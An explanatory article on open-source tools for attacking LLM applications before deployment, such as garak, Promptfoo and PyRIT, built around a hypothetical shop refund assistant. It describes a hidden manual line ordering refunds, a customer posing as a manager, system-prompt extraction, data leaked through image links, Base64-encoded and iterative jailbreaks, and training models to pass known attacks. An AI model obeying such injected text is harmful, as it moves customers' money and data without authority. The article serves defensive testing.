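# Open-source tools for security testing of LLM applications before deployment

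## What an LLM application is and how its security is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data, tools and permissions so that it can answer customers, search a company's files or write code. Anyone who can get text to the model can try to change what the application does, even without programming skill. Developers therefore attack their own applications before release. Free, open-source tools automate much of this testing by sending many hostile inputs and counting how many succeed.

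A hypothetical online shop is about to launch a customer-support assistant with an ordinary design. The assistant reads help documents, answers questions and can issue refunds.

### The parts of the refund assistant

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The application then does roughly this:

1. It starts with the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions to the model: be polite, stick to orders, refund only within 30 days.
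2. It searches the help documents and copies in the passages that look relevant. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
3. It adds the customer's message and sends everything to the model as one stretch of text.
4. The model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary code runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model.
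5. The support page displays the reply in the customer's browser.

Permissions matter at step four because the refund function has to run under some account. That could be the customer's own login, which can access only that customer's orders, or a shop-wide service account, which can access every customer's orders. The assistant counts as an *agent* because it calls tools and changes things outside the conversation.

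### How each part can fail

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a customer might persuade the shop's support assistant to write malware. This may embarrass the shop, but it doesn't move any money.

*Prompt injection* is the bigger worry here. It occurs when the model follows instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In the direct form, the user types the instructions. For example, a customer might claim to be a store manager and order the assistant to ignore the 30-day limit. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the model reads. A seller who can edit product manuals might add a line, invisible on the page, that tells any support assistant to refund the full price. An honest customer then triggers the attack by asking about the product, without the attacker ever talking to the assistant.

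The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two forms by what the attacker must control. In a direct attack, the attacker only needs to send messages, while in an indirect attack, they must be able to change a document or web page that the model will later read. A scan that only sends chat messages therefore doesn't test for indirect attacks.

Sources define "jailbreak" differently. *LLM01*, an older entry from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. NIST reserves "jailbreak" for attempts to get around restrictions on the model's output. A tool's jailbreak score therefore may or may not include attempts to take over the application, which can be checked by looking at the attacks the tool sent.

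*Data leakage* occurs when the assistant reveals information to someone who should not have it, such as another customer's address, an internal document from the search index, or the system prompt. In research cited by NIST, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. It is safer for a shop to assume that customers can read the system prompt and to keep passwords and secret rules out of it.

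*Unsafe handling of output* is a fault in the code that receives the model's text. If the support page treats a reply as web code, an attacker who can steer the reply can run a script in a customer's browser. A subtler attack puts private data in the address of an image link. When the browser automatically fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

That leaves *excessive permissions*, which OWASP calls excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives OWASP's three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The refund assistant would have all three if its tool could also edit orders, its service account could access every customer's records and large refunds needed no human approval.

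*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security firm NVISO, shows how this happens in practice. The firm built a small chatbot with tools for weather lookup, document retrieval and email. Its rules allowed ordinary users only the weather lookup, but the application put the user's role in front of each message as text and left the model to enforce it. In a first run of attacks on access control, NVISO found after a manual review that about 13% of the tests made the model take an unauthorised action. A few lines of code that check the user's role before a tool runs would block such calls, regardless of how the message is worded.

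These faults are more harmful in combination. The doctored manual is an indirect injection, but it costs the shop serious money only if the refund tool accepts any order and any amount. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that designers assume an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the tools.

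### The OWASP risk lists

Many tools sort their findings under two lists of risks from OWASP. OWASP published a new edition of one, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in August 2026 and describes it as grounded in thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The table takes the order and changes in rank from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security vendor Invicti. The table's examples apply each risk to the refund assistant.

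| 2026 rank and risk | 2025 rank | In the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | A line in a product manual triggers a refund |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | One customer sees another's address |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts any order and any amount |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | A model or add-on from a third party arrives already tampered with |
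| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants examples in chat logs that the shop uses for training |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cheap messages set off very expensive computation |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a refund policy and acts on it |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A planted document games the search index and comes up first |
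| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | The support page runs a script contained in a reply |

Codes in scan reports should include the edition year. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition but means misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a tool that still uses the 2025 numbering will appear to report a different problem.

OWASP's ranking is mostly opinion. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight, and the rest comes from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. For a team planning tests, the list is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of what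 will go wrong in its own product.

Agents have a separate list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 and which remains the current edition. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries with the codes ASI01 to ASI10:

- ASI01: agent goal hijack
- ASI02: tool misuse
- ASI03: identity and privilege abuse
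- ASI04: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05: unexpected code execution
- ASI06: memory and context poisoning
- ASI07: insecure communication between agents
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: exploitation of human trust in agents
- ASI10: rogue agents

OWASP has one list for LLM applications, where the model is a component in a program, and another for agentic applications, where the model acts, with tools, memory and downstream effects. The refund assistant falls under both. The doctored manual would count as prompt injection on the LLM list and as goal hijack on the agentic list, so adding up findings across the two would count the same fault twice.

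### Why conventional scanners miss these faults

A conventional web scanner sends requests that are known to break badly written software and looks for known signs of breakage, such as a database error. Other tools search source code for dangerous patterns. Both kinds of tool have little to match against when the attack is a polite paragraph in English and the fault is in how a model responds. The shop still needs them because they can find problems such as an outdated library or a support page that runs scripts.

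The underlying problem arises in step three above, where the shop's instructions, the help documents and the customer's message all reach the model in the same text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection has a proper fix. Programmers can send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. He expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

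Filtering out known attack phrases does not help much either, since an attacker can always reword an instruction. For the same reason, a clean result from a scanner that uses a fixed list of phrases shows that those phrases failed, but other wordings may still work.

Testing is also harder because, as NVISO points out, identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a prompt that has failed several times may succeed on the next try. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, a tester who sends it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. Ten tries catch it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and reaching 95% takes 29 tries. Testers of LLM applications therefore usually need to repeat an attack to measure how often it works, whereas conventional security tests mostly check whether a flaw exists.

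### The four parts of a scanner

A program called a *scanner* can handle repetition on this scale. It sends attacks to a target, judges the responses and reports the results. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) analyzed four scanners, including garak and PyRIT, in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* and found the same basic design in each.

The scanner starts with *attack prompts*, the hostile inputs. Some come from a fixed collection. A second language model writes others during the test, often from a description of the application, so that an attack on the refund assistant can mention orders and return windows.

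The scanner sends each attack prompt to the *target*, the model or application under attack, and records the response. An *evaluator* then decides whether the attack succeeded. Simple evaluators look for particular words or patterns, while others give a language model the response and a description of what counts as a violation. Evaluators make mistakes. For example, a reply that announces a refund looks like a successful attack even if no refund went through.

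The scanner collects these verdicts in a *report*. The main figure is usually the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that the evaluator marked as successful. If 12 of 400 attempts on the refund assistant succeed, the ASR is 3%. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what the 12 successful attempts achieved, because the ASR is the same for 12 rude replies as for 12 unauthorised refunds.

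### Testing a model and testing an application

A security test can target a bare model or the whole application, and the results mean different things. Brokman and colleagues ran their scanners on four models directly, without an application around them. Such a test can help a developer choose between models, because weaknesses in a model tend to carry over into the products that use it. But it leaves out the system prompt, help documents, refund tool, permissions and support page. NIST notes that the setting where a developer deploys a model can open new routes of attack and expose new data.

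The two results can differ in either direction. A model that resists nearly every jailbreak in a public collection may still obey the doctored manual, because its safety training did not cover refund requests. An easily fooled model may cost the shop nothing if ordinary code checks the order, the customer and the amount before each refund. To test the application, the shop has to send its attacks through the chat interface customers will use, logged in as a test customer, with the documents and tools connected and the payments faked.

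### Scan, baseline, red teaming and penetration test

Four terms for this kind of work overlap in everyday use:

- A *vulnerability scan* is a single automated run of a scanner against a target.
- A *baseline assessment* is a recorded, repeatable scan of one version of an application, against which the team compares later versions. The shop would run it before launch and again whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the refund tool.
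- *Red teaming* means playing a real adversary with a goal, such as getting a refund for an order that never existed, by whatever route works.
- A *penetration test* is a time-limited, authorised attack by specialists, who report the weaknesses they could exploit.

Vendors and researchers use terms such as "red teaming" and "baseline" loosely. Brokman and colleagues call their tools scanners but describe what the tools do as automated red teaming. NVISO divides red teaming into a security kind, which looks for broken access control or prompt injection, and a content kind, which tries to make the model produce harmful or unwanted text. It runs its own "red teaming" with a scanner. In *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), the penetration-testing firm 7ASecurity says a penetration test looks for every possible vulnerability to build a "secure baseline",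 meaning a sound level of security rather than a set of recorded results, while red teaming checks whether the defenders notice and respond to an attack.

A shop that buys a "red team assessment" could therefore receive anything from an overnight run of a free tool to weeks of work by specialists. It should ask who or what carries out the attacks, whether the target is the model or the finished assistant, and whether it will get the attack prompts and settings afterwards, which it needs to repeat the test on the next version.

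## Which open-source tools exist and who maintains them

The shop can choose among about ten free tools. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares them with six commercial products and doesn't name one as best overall, because the right choice depends on what a team wants to attack and who will run the test. A developer who wants to check every code change needs a different tool from a security specialist who wants to script a long conversation that targets the refund function.

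### The tools by the job they do

garak is the closest of them to a conventional vulnerability scanner, since it comes with a library of attacks that a tester can run as they are. Leon Derczynski, then a professor in Copenhagen, developed it in spring 2023, and the chip maker NVIDIA has hosted it since November 2024, according to *Garak (software)*, a Wikipedia article. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 "probes". A garak probe is a group of attack prompts aimed at one weakness, such as a jailbreak or a leaked system prompt. By default garak runs every active probe and collects five responses to each prompt. It can target a bare model or a whole application with a web address that programs can call.

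Promptfoo, Giskard and DeepTeam are test suites for applications. Developers keep the tests next to their code and can run them from continuous integration (CI), which automatically checks each change to a program. Promptfoo combines security tests with ordinary quality tests, known as evals, so the shop could use it to check both that the assistant quotes the correct return window and that it refuses a fake store manager. Giskard comes from a Paris company of the same name. Cankurt (2026) explains in *Promptfoo Alternatives* that Giskard can write test questions from a team's documents and check the answers against them, which would suit the shop's help pages. To use DeepTeam, a tester writes a short Python function that passes a message to the application and returns the reply. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists more than 50 kinds of vulnerability and more than 20 attack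 methods that the tester can choose from.

PyRIT provides components for building attacks. Microsoft (2024) released it in February 2024 for security professionals and machine learning engineers, who write Python code to combine attack strategies, targets and evaluators. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now also offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, so Cankurt's description of it as closer to a research framework than to a finished command-line tool is less true than it was. PyRIT can also operate a web browser, so a tester could attack the refund assistant through the chat page customers use.

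AI-Infra-Guard examines the software around the model. It is made by Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security laboratory that the Chinese technology company Tencent set up in 2019, according to the lab's *About Us*. The tool looks for known flaws in installed AI software. It also checks "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. If the shop offered its refund tool through an MCP server, AI-Infra-Guard could inspect that server. It also includes jailbreak tests and attacks on agents. NVIDIA's SkillSpector is a narrower tool that reads one skill and returns a list of findings, a risk score and recommendations, according to Pogorelec's *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month* (2026).

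The research tools are mostly for studying models and defences in general. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that gives agents set tasks and measures how well attacks and defences work against each other. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a framework for writing evaluations and comes with more than 200 ready-made ones. Meta publishes CyberSecEval 4, which tests both the security weaknesses of models and their skill at defensive work such as patching software. The institute's adaptation for Inspect, also titled *CyberSecEval 4*, covers insecure code, phishing and prompt injection in several languages, among other things, but leaves out the patching tests for now. The shop could use Inspect to test its assistant, but it would have to write most of the test itself.

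### Maintainers, licences and releases

The licences and release dates in the table come from Agent Security Index, which collected them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. The exceptions are garak and PyRIT, whose download pages listed newer versions in early December.

| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | Intended user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0, after 9 Nov 2026 | Security testers who want a ready-made scan |
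| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 Oct 2026 | Developers who test an application in CI |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | giskard-agents 1.0.6, 25 Oct 2026 | Data science and machine learning teams |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.9, 12 Nov 2025 (**stalled**) | Python developers |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1, after 9 Nov 2026 | Security teams that script their own attacks |
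| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9, 5 Nov 2026 | Teams that run agents, MCP servers and skills |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288, 7 Nov 2026 | Researchers and developers |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | MIT | 0.1.35, 27 Oct 2025 (**stalled**) | Researchers |

DeepTeam and AgentDojo had each gone about a year without a release. DeepTeam's developers were still changing its code in October 2026, so the project looks slow rather than abandoned. AgentDojo's code last changed in June, but a pause does less harm to a benchmark because researchers want the tasks to stay the same to compare results. Two smaller tools, FuzzyAI and promptmap, have never published a release on GitHub. FuzzyAI's code last changed in February 2026 and promptmap's in December 2025, so a team starting now has little reason to pick either.

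DeepTeam 1.0.9 came out before OWASP's August 2026 edition, so its findings still carry the 2025 codes. Inspect is updated more often. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), that version appeared on 26 September, and six weeks later the numbering had reached 0.3.288. A team that uses Inspect therefore needs to record which version produced each result.

### What a free licence leaves out

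Every tool in the table uses the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence. Both allow anyone, including a company, to use, change and sell the code without paying. promptmap uses the GPL, which also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. This requirement would hardly affect a company that only runs the tool internally.

A tool's owners can change the licence for later versions, but code they have already released keeps its licence. garak moved from the GPL to Apache, and DeepTeam's makers wrote in a May 2025 post, *DeepTeam*, that they had chosen Apache "for now".

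These licences apply to the code, but most of the cost of a scan comes from model calls. If the shop sends 400 attack prompts through garak with the default five responses each, its assistant has to answer 2,000 messages. The shop pays for each answer, including the system prompt and the help passages that go into the model every time. DeepTeam also needs a model to write the attacks, so every run adds charges from a model provider. Cankurt notes that Promptfoo has the same cost and that garak's ready-made attacks avoid it. (That advantage is smaller for the garak probes that adapt to the target, since these may need a model of their own.)

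Promptfoo also caps its free plan at 10,000 probes a month, according to *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A Promptfoo probe is a single request to the target, which is much smaller than a garak probe. The 2,000-message scan could therefore run five times a month, enough for a weekly scan but not for one on every code change. If the shop sent each attack prompt 29 times to catch attacks that work only occasionally, the monthly allowance would cover only 344 prompts. Attacks that take several messages would use it up even faster, since each message is a separate request.

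Promptfoo says it limits requests because of what it costs to run the models that write attacks and grade replies. This explanation is only partly convincing, because requests count against the limit even when a team uses its own models on its own hardware, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. A team that reaches the limit gets a warning or, in some cases, an error that stops it from using the hosted models. The MIT licence lets a team edit its own copy of the program but doesn't entitle it to more use of Promptfoo's servers.

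Companies also charge for features that help several people work together:

- Promptfoo keeps its central dashboard, team sharing, single sign-on and guaranteed support for paid plans, which it prices individually.
- Giskard sells a product called Giskard Hub for collaboration and scheduled scans.
- Confident AI has plans at $200 and $2,000 a month, and its platform adds managed attack libraries and scheduled runs to what DeepTeam does. The free version of DeepTeam can't use the platform's red teaming. Confident AI tells customers to ask its staff for a separate version.

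garak and PyRIT users get help from the developers and other users in public chat channels. That can work well, but nobody has promised the shop an answer on the day before its launch.

### What data leaves the team's machines

Testing an application that uses a hosted model sends every attack prompt to the company that runs the model, along with any documents and customer records the application adds. The application's operator accepts the same flow of data when real customers use it. Some testing tools also send data to other companies.

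Promptfoo needs the most care, because what it sends depends on the settings. The table follows Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*.

| Setup | What Promptfoo's servers receive during a security test |
| --- | --- |
| Default, with no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login | A description of the application, the attack settings and the tester's email address; for grading, each attack prompt, the reply and the grading criteria |
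| The team's own OpenAI key | Usually only usage statistics, unless the team picks attacks or features that need Promptfoo's servers |
| Remote generation switched off | Usage statistics, licence checks and data from any cloud features still in use |
| Paid on-premise version | Nothing |

Some attacks are an exception to the second row because they run only with Promptfoo's hosted models, whatever key the team supplies. They include indirect prompt injection, attempts to reach another user's records and a set of tests for online shops. The refund assistant needs these tests most, so a shop that switches off remote generation for privacy loses much of the tool's value. Another command, which creates poisoned documents for testing a search index, always sends the complete documents to Promptfoo. The company also warns users not to enter real passwords or access keys in its setup forms, because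 the forms can pass them on.

Promptfoo runs on the tester's computer, but its *Frequently asked questions* states that it sends prompts to whichever model provider the tester has chosen. Security tests with the default settings also involve Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's advertised claim that evals run "100% locally" and that prompts never leave the user's machine is therefore true only in a narrow sense, and only for ordinary quality tests.

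garak and PyRIT run on the tester's machine and connect to the models that the tester selects, and garak saves its results in local files. DeepTeam also runs locally, but its standard setup needs an OpenAI key. OpenAI then receives the attack prompts and the replies that its model judges, unless the team connects another model. Confident AI's commercial version uploads the results to the company's platform even when the attacks run on the customer's own computer.

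A self-hosted tool may still contact its vendor. Pogorelec reports that Future AGI, an open-source platform for testing agents, registers each self-hosted copy with the company and sends it the administrators' email addresses. AI-Infra-Guard's default installation has no login, and AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard* warns against putting it on a public network, where strangers could use it.

For all of these tools, the shop should fill its test system with invented customers, because a successful leakage attack puts a customer's record into the reply, which then goes to whoever runs the evaluator.

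### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and the end of Evals

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents as "coworkers", and to keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the free tool would keep working with any model or application and would support a wide range of providers. Their company had 23 people at the time. By April, Promptfoo's project page described it as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence.

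Three months after the announcement, OpenAI began to close Evals, its own hosted service in which developers stored test cases, ran models on them and graded the output. Evals could also test other companies' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told users on 3 June, made existing evals read-only on 31 October and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement.

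Moving to Promptfoo takes manual work. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells developers to rebuild their prompts, test cases and grading rules in a Promptfoo configuration file. Scores may not match the old ones exactly. OpenAI also advises developers to check every rebuilt grader, especially one that relies on a language model, before using it to decide whether a new version is worse.

Evals was a general quality tool rather than a security scanner, but its closure does affect teams that had written their own safety checks there. Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that a release system may keep reporting a pass even though the test never ran. A team can guard against this by making the release fail when no new result arrives.

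### Whether it matters that a model seller owns the tool

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which many developers use to test models from Anthropic, Google and other rivals. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, from the investment research site Sacra, treats this as a problem of trust more than of compatibility. Promptfoo still works with the rivals' models, but companies that buy from several providers now have a reason to prefer a testing tool independent of all of them. Cankurt also found that some teams wanted a tool that no model provider owns, but noted that little had changed in the short term for existing Promptfoo users.

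OpenAI's ownership could disadvantage its rivals even if nobody intends it to. Engineers at OpenAI will naturally try new attacks on OpenAI's models first, and the company can then train its models to resist them. A rival's model, without that training, would score worse on the same attacks. Support for rivals' new features could also arrive late. The data is a more immediate concern. With the default settings, an OpenAI subsidiary receives descriptions of applications built on competitors' models, along with those models' replies to attacks. So far this is an argument about incentives, and Cankurt gives no example of a skewed result.

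Because the code is open, anyone can read how the program works, and others could copy it and continue developing it if OpenAI neglected it. Such copies, called forks, can be useful. For example, the US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a fork of AgentDojo that connects it to Inspect.

A fork of Promptfoo would preserve the program that runs the tests and the attacks that work with a team's own models, but not the servers behind indirect prompt injection and the other hosted attacks. Outsiders can't inspect those servers either. The conflict of interest is greatest there, because the hosted service both generates attacks and receives the replies. A fork would also need maintainers, and keeping up with new models and attacks is a lot of work for volunteers.

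Switching tools may not remove the conflict of interest. Microsoft (PyRIT) and Tencent (AI-Infra-Guard) sell access to AI models, and NVIDIA (garak) publishes its own, so all three companies have a stake in the test results. A government developed Inspect, while academic researchers and a start-up developed AgentDojo. Giskard and Confident AI sell testing products rather than models.

Most acquirers in the commercial market have been security and software companies. Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security in August of that year for about $180 million, according to Cankurt. Agent Security Index lists three more deals. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026, but the deal had not closed by 9 November. Sacra names SPLX among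 the neutral alternatives to Promptfoo. SPLX is neutral between model makers, but Zscaler, as a security company, has an interest in finding problems that its other products can fix.

The conflict matters less if the shop is comparing one version of its refund assistant with the next, because a steady bias in the tool affects both and largely cancels out. It matters more if the shop is choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, since a small bias could decide the outcome. In that case, the shop should repeat the comparison with a second tool or have Promptfoo grade the replies with a model from a third company. It should also read some of the replies itself.

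## How the tools produce attacks

The free tools differ most in where their attack prompts come from. garak mostly takes them from a fixed library. Promptfoo uses a language model to write them for a specific application. PyRIT can use an attacking model to hold a whole conversation with the target. The tools have borrowed from each other, but the three methods still differ in cost and in what they miss.

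### Fixed libraries: garak

garak consists of interchangeable parts, and NVIDIA's names for them take some getting used to:

- A *generator* is the connection to the target. It produces the replies, not the attacks.
- A *probe* supplies the attack prompts for one weakness.
- A *buff* changes those prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encoding them.
- A *detector* is garak's kind of evaluator. It checks each reply for the failure that the probe tried to cause.
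- A *harness* runs the probes and passes the replies to the right detectors.

To scan the refund assistant, the shop writes a short configuration file. It gives the web address of the test copy, a login key, and the places where the customer's message and the assistant's reply appear in the data. According to garak's overview of a run and garak's notes on its standard harness, the scan then goes roughly like this:

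1. garak works out which probes to run and opens the connection to the assistant.
2. The harness runs the probes one at a time, in order of name.
3. Each probe produces its prompts. If the tester has switched on a buff, the altered prompts replace the originals unless the tester asks for both.
4. garak sends each prompt five times and records every reply.
5. The detector recommended for that probe scores the replies. The tester can switch on extra detectors for a slower, more thorough check.
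6. garak writes a complete log, a shorter "hit log" of successful attacks and a web page that summarises the run.

In an example from garak's *reading the results*, a detector accepted 17 of 20 replies, so garak reported a failure rate of 15%.

According to garak's developers, a default run sends 80,000 requests or more, which often takes days and sometimes weeks if garak sends them one at a time. For a target on a remote server, they recommend sending up to 32 at once. If each answer takes five seconds, 80,000 requests would take more than four and a half days one at a time, but about three and a half hours 32 at a time. A real scan would take longer than that because garak finishes each probe before it starts the next.

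The shop can also send fewer requests. Cutting the five repeats to two removes 60% of the requests but lowers the chance of catching an attack that works one time in ten from 41% to 19%. The developers advise against using only one. Another setting limits how many prompts a probe produces, with a default of 256 in garak. The limit doesn't work on every probe, and lowering it makes the results less accurate.

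It makes more sense for the shop to drop irrelevant probes, such as the one that tries to get the model to produce Windows product keys and those that test for slurs or nonexistent software packages. The probes for prompt injection, system prompt extraction and attacks on the web page that displays the reply cover greater risks to the refund assistant.

Encoded attacks are also worth keeping, even when testing a strong model. In an older example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to them than an earlier model, probably because a model can't follow a hidden instruction it can't decode.

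A fixed library is the easiest method to repeat. If the shop keeps the same garak version and settings, most probes will send the same prompts next month, so any change in those probes' results comes from the assistant or from chance. The library also covers a wide range of known weaknesses. But none of its prompts were written to test the shop's 30-day limit, so a good garak result is weak evidence that the assistant follows its refund rules.

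Attack libraries also become less useful as they age. The garak guide *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to cite a public source for each new probe, preferably an academic paper. This lets testers check where an attack came from, but people who train models can read the same papers and teach a model to refuse those prompts and near copies of them. That raises the model's score without making it much safer against other attacks. The paper that introduced the tool, *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), warns that defenders might work towards high scores on known vulnerabilities without caring whether the protection generalises.

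Updates slow the rate at which a tool's attacks become outdated. For example, 0DIN's *Probes* offers packs that add newly disclosed jailbreaks to garak. But by the time a pack is released, the model's developer may also know about the jailbreaks in it.

The tool's creators saw a further problem with running through a set list of prompts, which they called brittle. They therefore included a probe with its own attacking model, trained on conversations that had made other models fail, which adapts to the target's replies. NVIDIA has since added other adaptive probes. Webster, in *Promptfoo vs Garak*, describes garak as focused on single replies, but that is out of date. (Webster co-founded Promptfoo, so he was also describing a competitor.)

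Jailbreak scores can also mislead because a model that does something forbidden after an elaborate role-play might have done the same when asked plainly. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer feature that addresses this by separating the *technique*, such as the role-play, from the *intent*, the behaviour that the attacker wants. A tester can then try one technique on many behaviours and compare the results with plain requests. The shop could make the same comparison by hand by plainly asking for a refund on day 45. If the assistant pays, the fault is in its ordinary behaviour, and better protection against jailbreaks won't fix it. garak's developers still called the feature experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

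### Attacks written for the application: Promptfoo

Promptfoo starts from a description of the application, called the *purpose*. The example in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* covers a healthcare assistant's features, the records it can and can't access, its users, its security measures and some sample patient numbers. The shop would write that its assistant answers questions about orders and refunds purchases within 30 days, and that customers may see only their own orders. It would also describe what an order number looks like.

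Promptfoo uses this description both to write the attacks and to grade the replies. If the shop leaves out the 30-day limit, the attacking model may never test it, and the grader may pass a reply that grants a refund in the fourth month. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* therefore treats a detailed purpose as the most important part of the setup.

The tester then chooses *plugins*, each of which produces attacks for one kind of fault. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157, including plugins for reaching another user's records, using functions meant for staff and extracting the system prompt. The shop can also write its own rules. One of Promptfoo's sample rules, which fits the refund assistant almost exactly, forbids refunds outside the return window unless the customer has an exception code approved by a manager. Promptfoo advises testers to put one rule in each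 policy, state any exceptions and mention the pressure tactics customers are likely to use.

*Strategies* change how an attack reaches the target. A simple strategy encodes the text, for example in Base64, which turns it into letters and digits that a keyword filter won't recognise. A more expensive strategy works by trial and error. As Promptfoo's *Architecture* explains, the program sends an attack, evaluates the reply and uses the result to write the next attempt. It stops when it finds a vulnerability or reaches the limit on attempts.

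A Promptfoo example file on the code-sharing site DagsHub gives the formula for the number of tests:

**tests = tests per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies)**

The 1 stands for the original attacks, which Promptfoo also runs without any strategy unless the tester turns them off, according to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*. Suppose the shop picks eight plugins, including two of its own refund policies, and keeps the default of five tests for each. It also adds Base64 and a trial-and-error strategy limited to ten attempts.

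| Part of the scan | Tests | Messages to the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original attacks (8 × 5) | 40 | 40 |
| The same attacks in Base64 | 40 | 40 |
| The same attacks with up to ten attempts each | 40 | up to 400 |
| **Total** | **120** | **up to 480** |

Promptfoo also grades up to 480 replies and writes up to 400 attempts, so a scan of 120 tests can take about 1,360 model calls. That doesn't include the calls that produce the original attacks, a step that usually takes about five minutes according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*.

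Other settings multiply the total again. If the shop tests the assistant as both an ordinary customer and a manager, it needs a separate set of attacks for each. Testing in three languages triples the number. With both changes, the scan could send 2,880 messages, so the free plan's 10,000 monthly requests would cover only three scans. The extra languages may still be worth the money, because models often resist attacks less well in languages with less training data, such as Bengali or Swahili.

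Webster writes that Promptfoo generates thousands of attack variations. With the default five tests per plugin and two strategies, a tester would have to switch on all 157 plugins to get 2,355 tests. The shop's 120 tests, only 15 for each rule, are more typical of a scan for one small application.

In NVISO's test of its own chatbot, the share of successful attacks rose from about 13% to about 27% with a trial-and-error strategy. Those figures include NVISO's manual corrections of the grader's mistakes. The samples were probably tiny, so a couple of lucky attacks could account for most of the difference. NVISO used three plugins, which produce 15 tests at the default setting, and its first result matches 2 successes in 15.

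The limit on attempts also affects which attacks a scan finds. NVISO cites research in which a related method needed 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o. A scan that stops after ten attempts would miss many attacks that need that many tries. Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* recommends a more elaborate attacker, which remembers what it has tried, for production systems where finding every problem matters more than cost. It recommends the cheaper strategy for early versions and very large scans.

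Generated attacks are harder to repeat than attacks from a library because the model writes different ones each time. If 4 of 40 attacks succeed against the old version of the assistant and 6 of 40 new attacks succeed against the new version, the shop can't tell whether the assistant got worse or the attacks got better. It can avoid this by generating the attacks once, saving them and running them against both versions. That works less well with trial-and-error strategies, which write new attempts during the scan.

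The quality of the attacks also depends heavily on the model that writes them. Promptfoo calls the choice of model "extremely important" and warns that models running on a team's own computer mostly write poor attacks. However, its default is GPT-5, and its example of a state-of-the-art attacker is GPT-4.1. Both are now well behind the best models, so the shop should choose a newer one. The same setting normally selects the grader too, so changing the model can alter the ASR even if the assistant and the saved attacks stay the same.

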